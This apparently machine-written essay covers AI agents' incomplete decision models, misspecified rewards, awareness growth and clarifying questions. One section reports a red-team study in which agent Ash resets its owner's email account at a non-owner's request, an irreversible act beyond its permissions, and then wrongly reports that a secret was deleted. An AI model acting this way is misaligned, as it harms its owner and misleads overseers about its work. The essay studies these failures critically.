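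Some beliefs have no effect on behaviour in the old setting. For example, one definition calls a decision fair to a patient if her chance of recovery would have been the same had she belonged to another group. Suppose 70 per cent of a group's patients recover. The system might believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of them would have recovered had they belonged to the other group, and its choices in the old setting would be the same whichever figure it believed.

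These are worst-case limits, and they allow for beliefs that few people would find plausible. An observer can narrow them by assuming something about how blood pressure works. Abels and colleagues successfully predicted behaviour in one game from behaviour in another, which shows that past behaviour can be useful even without a guarantee. Watching an agent in several settings also helps, particularly if some of them share features with the new one. The hospital could remove the uncertainty by trying both treatments on patients who take the drug and letting the system learn from the results, but the setting would then no longer be new for those patients.

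## How an AI agent sets the limits of its own problem

The hospital's system chose between two treatments because its designers had given it those two. An assistant that books travel or answers email has to work out for itself which options to compare, which of their effects to count and which of its other tasks to take into account. It then picks the action that scores best in its model, which may be a bad choice once the things the model leaves out are considered.

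Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to get her to Tuesday's meeting as cheaply as possible. It compares every flight on the route and buys one for £90. A sleeper train costs £60 and stops a street away from the meeting, but the assistant never considered trains.

An agent's model can also leave out an effect of its actions. According to a well-known story, a governor in British India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) turns the story into a small model. The Governor expects the bounty to make people hunt snakes, which would cut the snake population from 1 to 0 and raise his utility from −2 to −1 (he still has to pay the bounty). But people also breed snakes, and some escape, so the population rises to 2 and his utility falls to −5.

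The model may also lack a link to another task. Suppose the traveller has asked for a dentist's appointment too. Her diary is free on Monday, so the assistant books four o'clock. The best flight leaves on Monday at half past five, so it books that as well. Either booking would have been fine without the other, but together they leave her too little time to get to the airport. People who bracket narrowly make the same kind of mistake with some pairs of choices.

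An agent can make such mistakes even if everything in its model is true. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is in fact shorter, so checking the tool's distances would not reveal what is wrong with its advice. The hiker takes the path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

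### Rewards that leave something out

Designers can build the same gap into a system by giving it a reward function that includes only some of what a person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when pursuing such a reward is bound to leave the person worse off. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. The reward rises with some of them and doesn't depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so once the system has used them all, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

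Suppose the traveller cares about her savings and her rest, and the assistant can always turn one unit of rest into one unit of savings by booking earlier departures and worse hotels. Let her utility be −2^(−*s*) − 2^(−*r*), where *s* is her savings and *r* her rest, both measured from a comfortable middle level. Each unit of either that she loses then hurts twice as much as the one before.

| Savings | Rest | Her utility |
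|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.06 |
| 6 | −6 | −64.02 |

If she starts in the first row and tells the assistant only to increase her savings, it helps her at first. After the second row it makes her steadily worse off, and its reward gives it no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute the reward ignores ends at its lowest possible level. The result can still be an improvement. If the traveller's rest could never fall below −1, she would finish with a utility of −2.5, which is better than where she started. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the result must be disastrous. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any outcome we name, however bad, a system that keeps optimizing will end up with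 one at least as bad, provided some ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the reward includes, as long as it leaves out at least one.

This argument depends mainly on the limit on resources. The traveller loses nothing while the assistant can still save money by searching more sites, and the trouble starts only when it has found all of those savings. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the reward, and it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. An assistant that books one trip and stops may never get past the second row. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works that discuss limiting how powerfully such systems optimize.

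A reward can also include too much, such as credit for steps on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a little credit for reaching such a step. If it can stay there, it may earn more by staying than by going on to the goal, so even a slightly wrong reward can ruin the result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up remove the problem. If the system has to leave every ignored attribute exactly as it was, any increase in a suitably chosen reward benefits the person. But the system would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed. In the table, all the resources are in use, so an assistant that couldn't change the traveller's rest could do nothing.

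The person can also keep changing the reward. At regular intervals she reviews the current state and names the attributes she now values most relative to the resources they use. The traveller would name savings in the first row and stop the assistant at the second. This is sure to help only if the system makes only small changes between checks and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system might give up a week of her sleep to save a penny, and she can be sure of preventing that only by switching it off at the start. If she combines the two remedies, each time letting the system trade only between the attribute she values most and the one she values least, she eventually reaches the best possible state.

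These remedies are useful for an attribute that the person knows about but couldn't put into the reward. They require her to judge how much each attribute matters at the moment, including those that the reward ignores. If neither she nor the assistant has thought about sleep, she won't know to add it until she is tired. (Inverse reward design would at least have the assistant treat her instruction as incomplete evidence of what she wants.)

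### The agent that reset its email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and control of a virtual computer. One researcher, Natalie, asked Ash, her colleague Chris's agent, to keep a secret and emailed it a made-up password. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email.

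Ash had no tool for deleting an email. It suggested partial solutions, but Natalie kept pressing, so it looked for other tools until it found that it could reset the whole email account on its own machine. It called this a "nuclear" solution, asked Natalie to confirm, and went ahead when she did. Ash lost access to its mail, and Chris had to manually reinstall a system that had taken a long time to set up. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

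Ash missed the easy option of asking Natalie to change the password. It also overlooked that Chris would lose the use of the mail system and that the provider's copy would survive. As it searched, Ash kept adding options without considering their consequences. It did ask before acting, but it asked the person who wanted the email gone rather than the owner of the account.

Shapira and colleagues compare the case to the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out what an action will and won't change. In their view, Ash didn't realise that the reset would affect Chris. This is less certain because Ash called the reset "nuclear", which shows that it at least considered the action drastic. It may have recognised the damage and given it too little weight, in which case a more complete model of the reset's effects would not have fixed the problem.

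The researchers were looking for failures and didn't try to measure how common they are, so the case shows only that an agent can do this. The agents in the study usually went back to their operators for detailed instructions, even after being told to act on their own, so reluctance to ask wasn't the general problem.

### What to believe after a discovery

An agent that discovers a missing possibility has to fit it into the rest of its model. Dietrich gives the example of a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power station on an island. The planner may have forgotten about tsunamis, or may have considered them without asking which direction they would come from. Remembering tsunamis expands the list of states, and distinguishing the directions refines it. Both are awareness growth, the discovery of states, options or consequences that a decision-maker's model did not contain.

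Ordinary Bayesian updating covers only evidence about possibilities the agent has already thought of. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding new ones, called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates it with someone who gives cold, rainy weather a probability of 40 per cent and cold, snowy weather 10 per cent. If she then thinks of mist and gives it 20 per cent, her other probabilities shrink by a fifth. Rain falls to 32 per cent and snow to 8, so rain is still four times as likely as snow. The rule doesn't determine how much probability mist should get.

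Mahtani objects with a pair of cases. In one, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. She thinks each equally likely to be the singer until it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. The guest believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. Here are reasonable probabilities for both:

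| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 50% | 40% |
| Bob | 50% | 40% |
| Another tenant | – | 20% |
| | | |
| Heads | 50% | 50% |
| Tails, with a lion | 50% | 40% |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | – | 10% |

In the flat, Bob and the landlord stay equally likely to be singing, so the chance that a tenant is singing rises to 60 per cent. With the coin, the probability of heads stays the same and the lion becomes less likely, because a new picture on one side can't make a fair coin land on that side more often. Yet the two cases started with the same probabilities and have the same logical structure, so no rule based only on those two features can give the right answer in both. Mahtani also considers a restricted rule, which keeps the odds of two old possibilities only if the new one is irrelevant to them. This rule gives the right answer in the flat, but with the coin it would wrongly lower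 the probability of heads along with that of the lion.

Suppose the assistant gives the evening flight a 10 per cent chance of delay, having considered only fog as a cause. Then it learns that the crew may strike. How it should revise the estimate depends on where the 10 per cent came from. If it came from records of past delays, those records already include strikes, so the total should stay the same and fog should account for less of it. If it came from a weather forecast, the strike adds to the risk and the total should rise.

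The restricted rule comes from *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, in which Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. They argue that a discovery can change how a person understands the old possibilities, so there is no way to identify which beliefs it leaves unchanged. One of their examples concerns a cinema whose films are in French or German. Suppose, extending it slightly, that someone who has thought only of thrillers and comedies considers German twice as likely as French. She then remembers dramas, gives them a probability of 25 per cent, and knows that this cinema's dramas are always French. She now considers German and French equally likely. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could answer this example by applying the rule only to fully specified states, such as "German thriller" and "French comedy", whose odds haven't changed,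 but that answer doesn't work for the coin.

Other papers try to repair the Bayesian account or keep it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) allows a discovery to rule out some old states. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) answers Mahtani with a two-step process in which a person first settles how the new possibility relates to the old ones, then assigns probabilities. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson) argues that ordinary Bayesianism still works if we treat every discovery as a refinement. An assistant could do this by reserving 5 per cent for "something else" and taking the probability of a strike from that. Roussos's order seems right for the delayed flight, because the assistant can't assign probabilities until it knows whether its figure for delays already includes strikes.

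*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) builds awareness growth into a learning system. When the system encounters a new state, it adds it to its model with a neutral starting value and learns from there. The paper proves that the system learns about as efficiently as existing methods that never encounter unexpected states. But the system discovers a state by entering it, which would be too late for an agent that had just reset an email account.

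### Revising utilities, and when there is no need

Discoveries can also change how an agent values outcomes. Dietrich proves that, under six axioms, a person's probabilities for events she still thinks of in the same way keep their proportions, much as in reverse Bayesianism, while enough probabilities of objective risks never change. The utilities of outcomes she still thinks of in the same way can change only by a rescaling that preserves the ratios of the gaps between them. For example, the traveller assigned a utility of 100 to reaching the meeting for £90, 97 to reaching it for £120 and 0 to missing it. After a discovery, these could become 60, 58.5 and 10, because the two gaps are still in the ratio 3 to 97.

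Dietrich shows that a single scale may not work at every stage. Suppose the agent ranks *a* above *b* when she is aware of only those two outcomes, and likewise *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Any two of these stages share only one outcome, so she obeys the rule, but no single scale fits all three.

The rule does not cover outcomes that a discovery splits into more specific ones. If "reaches the meeting for £90" splits into arriving before the hotel desk closes and arriving after, these two outcomes replace the old one and can have any utilities.

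Grant and Quiggin ask when an agent could have managed without the discovery. They prove that a limited model picks the same act as a complete one under two conditions. The first is that utility has the form

*U* = *u* + *v* + *kuv*,

where *u* depends only on choices and events inside the model, *v* depends only on those outside it, and *k* is a constant. (1 + *ku* and 1 + *kv* must be positive, so that what happens outside can make a choice matter more or less but can't reverse it.) The second is that the events inside the model are independent of those outside. If *k* is zero, the two parts simply add up and the agent doesn't need the second condition.

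Choosing a seat on the plane probably passes this test, because the hotel costs the same wherever the traveller sits. Choosing the flight fails, because the landing time affects the hotel's price, so *v* depends on a choice inside the model. A person with constant absolute risk aversion, who can safely ignore independent risks, meets the first condition for sums of money that add together. If both conditions hold at every stage as her awareness grows, she will regard an earlier choice as a mistake only because of news that arrived after she made it.

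An agent can't fully check these conditions, because they concern things it hasn't thought of, but it can sometimes see that they fail. For example, an email account that the agent uses for all its work, and that its owner also uses, is plainly not separate from everything else.

### Deciding when to widen the frame

In *Defeasible Decisions*, the computer scientist Ronald Loui treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis can defeat. He imagines choosing between renting an Alfa, which his department may pay for, and renting an economy car, which has a utility of 2. He puts the chance that the department will pay at 0.4, and the Alfa's utility at 10 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The Alfa's expected utility is 3.4, so he should rent it. But when he also considers how his department's chairman will react, the Alfa's two utilities fall to 8 and −4. Its expected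 utility is then 0.8, so he should rent the economy car.

An agent that works this way always has an answer ready and can improve it while time allows. But a fuller argument doesn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose the Alfa would impress a client, which adds 2 to its utility whoever pays. Its expected utility is then 2.8, so it is the best choice after all. If Loui had stopped after thinking of the chairman, he would have chosen worse than if he had never thought of him.

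Halpern and colleagues give the agent a reason to look for surprises. Their agent knows that its model may be incomplete but can't say how. It values an act at

*ξ* × *v** + (1 − *ξ*) × (the act's expected value in its current model),

where *ξ* is its estimate of the chance that the act will reveal something it couldn't have foreseen, and *v** is the value it places on such a discovery. Suppose *v** is 12. Using the familiar booking site is worth 9 and has a 1 per cent chance of a surprise, which comes to 9.03. Trying an unfamiliar site is worth 5 and has a 40 per cent chance, which comes to 7.8. The assistant stays with the familiar site. If that site were worth only 6, its total would be 6.06, and the assistant would explore.

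Without such an incentive, an agent may never find its mistake. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that prays before every sunrise, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe keeps its belief. The Governor discovered his mistake when the cobras multiplied, but an assistant that books only nonstop flights will never see the traveller accept a connection. The formula's weakness is that the agent has to guess *ξ* and *v** using the model it distrusts. The agent may also benefit from the discovery while somebody else bears the consequences, as Chris did.

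Asking the user is often easier than finding out by experiment. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that can act immediately, do nothing, or let a person decide. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot will always let her decide. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will let her decide only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants.

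For example, an AI assistant is choosing whether to book a traveller a cheap flight with a layover. The flight is worth 10 to her if she doesn't mind layovers and −20 if she does, and not booking is worth 0. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure that she doesn't mind, booking at once is worth 4 on average. Asking first is worth 8 if she always answers correctly, and it beats booking at once as long as she answers wrongly less than a third of the time. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure, asking is better only if she answers wrongly less than about a tenth of the time, and if it is certain, it gains nothing by asking.

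This only helps with doubts the assistant already has. It can't ask about layovers if it hasn't noticed that the flight has one. Benk and Sokol suggest that AI tools should also help people settle their goals, alternatives and criteria before recommending anything. The hiker's tool could have asked whether the hiker wanted the shortest path even though a storm was coming, and the traveller's assistant could ask what else she has to arrange for Monday.

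### How often agents ask

Current agents often fail to ask for the facts they need. *From Questions to Decisions* (Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) tested four leading language models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. The tasks also included similar-sounding facts that made no difference to the best plan. The models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the relevant facts.

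In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who don't state all their requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8 per cent of the time. No other model reached 5 per cent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found a similar spread among older models on office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average about halfway through the work.

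These rates don't measure how often the models should have asked, since an agent can sometimes fill a gap correctly by itself. *AgentAbstain* (2026) deals with this by using pairs of similar cases, one in which the agent should go ahead and one in which it shouldn't. It also cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Asking the user doesn't always produce the missing fact. In 79 sessions with 19 people, Koutsopoulos and colleagues found that 43 per cent of users' replies after an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user left it out only 7 per cent of the time, so tests with simulated users may overstate how well asking works. Simulated users can also mislead an agent, and in *PersonaCUABench* 9 per cent of their answers contradicted the task. When an agent asked about an unstated requirement on an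 information task, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

The estimates in *AM-Bench* (2026) suggest that clarification helps most when the goal is unclear, raising the success rate by about 15 percentage points. Clarification did little to stop agents from breaking constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask better questions by rewarding questions that recover missing information. The results of Koutsopoulos and colleagues suggest a different training target, because a question can recover a lot of information without changing the plan.

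### The cost of looking further

Every question and extra detail takes time. In *AM-Bench*, clarifying a missing goal added an estimated 17,800 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to a task. The traveller also has to read the questions, and if the assistant asks about every minor choice, it may save her little effort over booking the flight herself.

A sensible agent would stop checking when the next check costs more than it is likely to save. If looking up the hotel's hours has a one in ten chance of saving the traveller £20, it is worth £2, and the assistant should do it unless the fare is about to go up by more than that. But the one in ten is a guess, and the assistant could spend time improving it, and then more time deciding whether that was worthwhile. Loui calls this Hamlet's problem. He pairs it with "turning stones", the problem of knowing that a consideration is irrelevant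 without first looking at it. His answer to both is that an agent has to take its chances at some point. Its designers can compare search strategies in advance, so that it doesn't have to justify each step as it goes.

A wider frame can also lead an agent beyond its task. Once the assistant considers the meeting as well as the flight, it may notice that a video call would be cheaper than any ticket. That is worth mentioning to the traveller, but she didn't ask it to email her client and suggest one. An agent can consider an option without having permission to carry it out. The assistant may also find reasons to read her medical records or bank statements, since either could affect what she wants from a trip, but it should get her permission first.

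How long an agent should keep looking also depends on whether it can undo the act. If the £90 ticket is refundable until midnight, the assistant can buy it now and check the hotel afterwards. Ash couldn't undo the reset, and a short delay would have done almost no harm, so it should have left the email in place until Chris replied.
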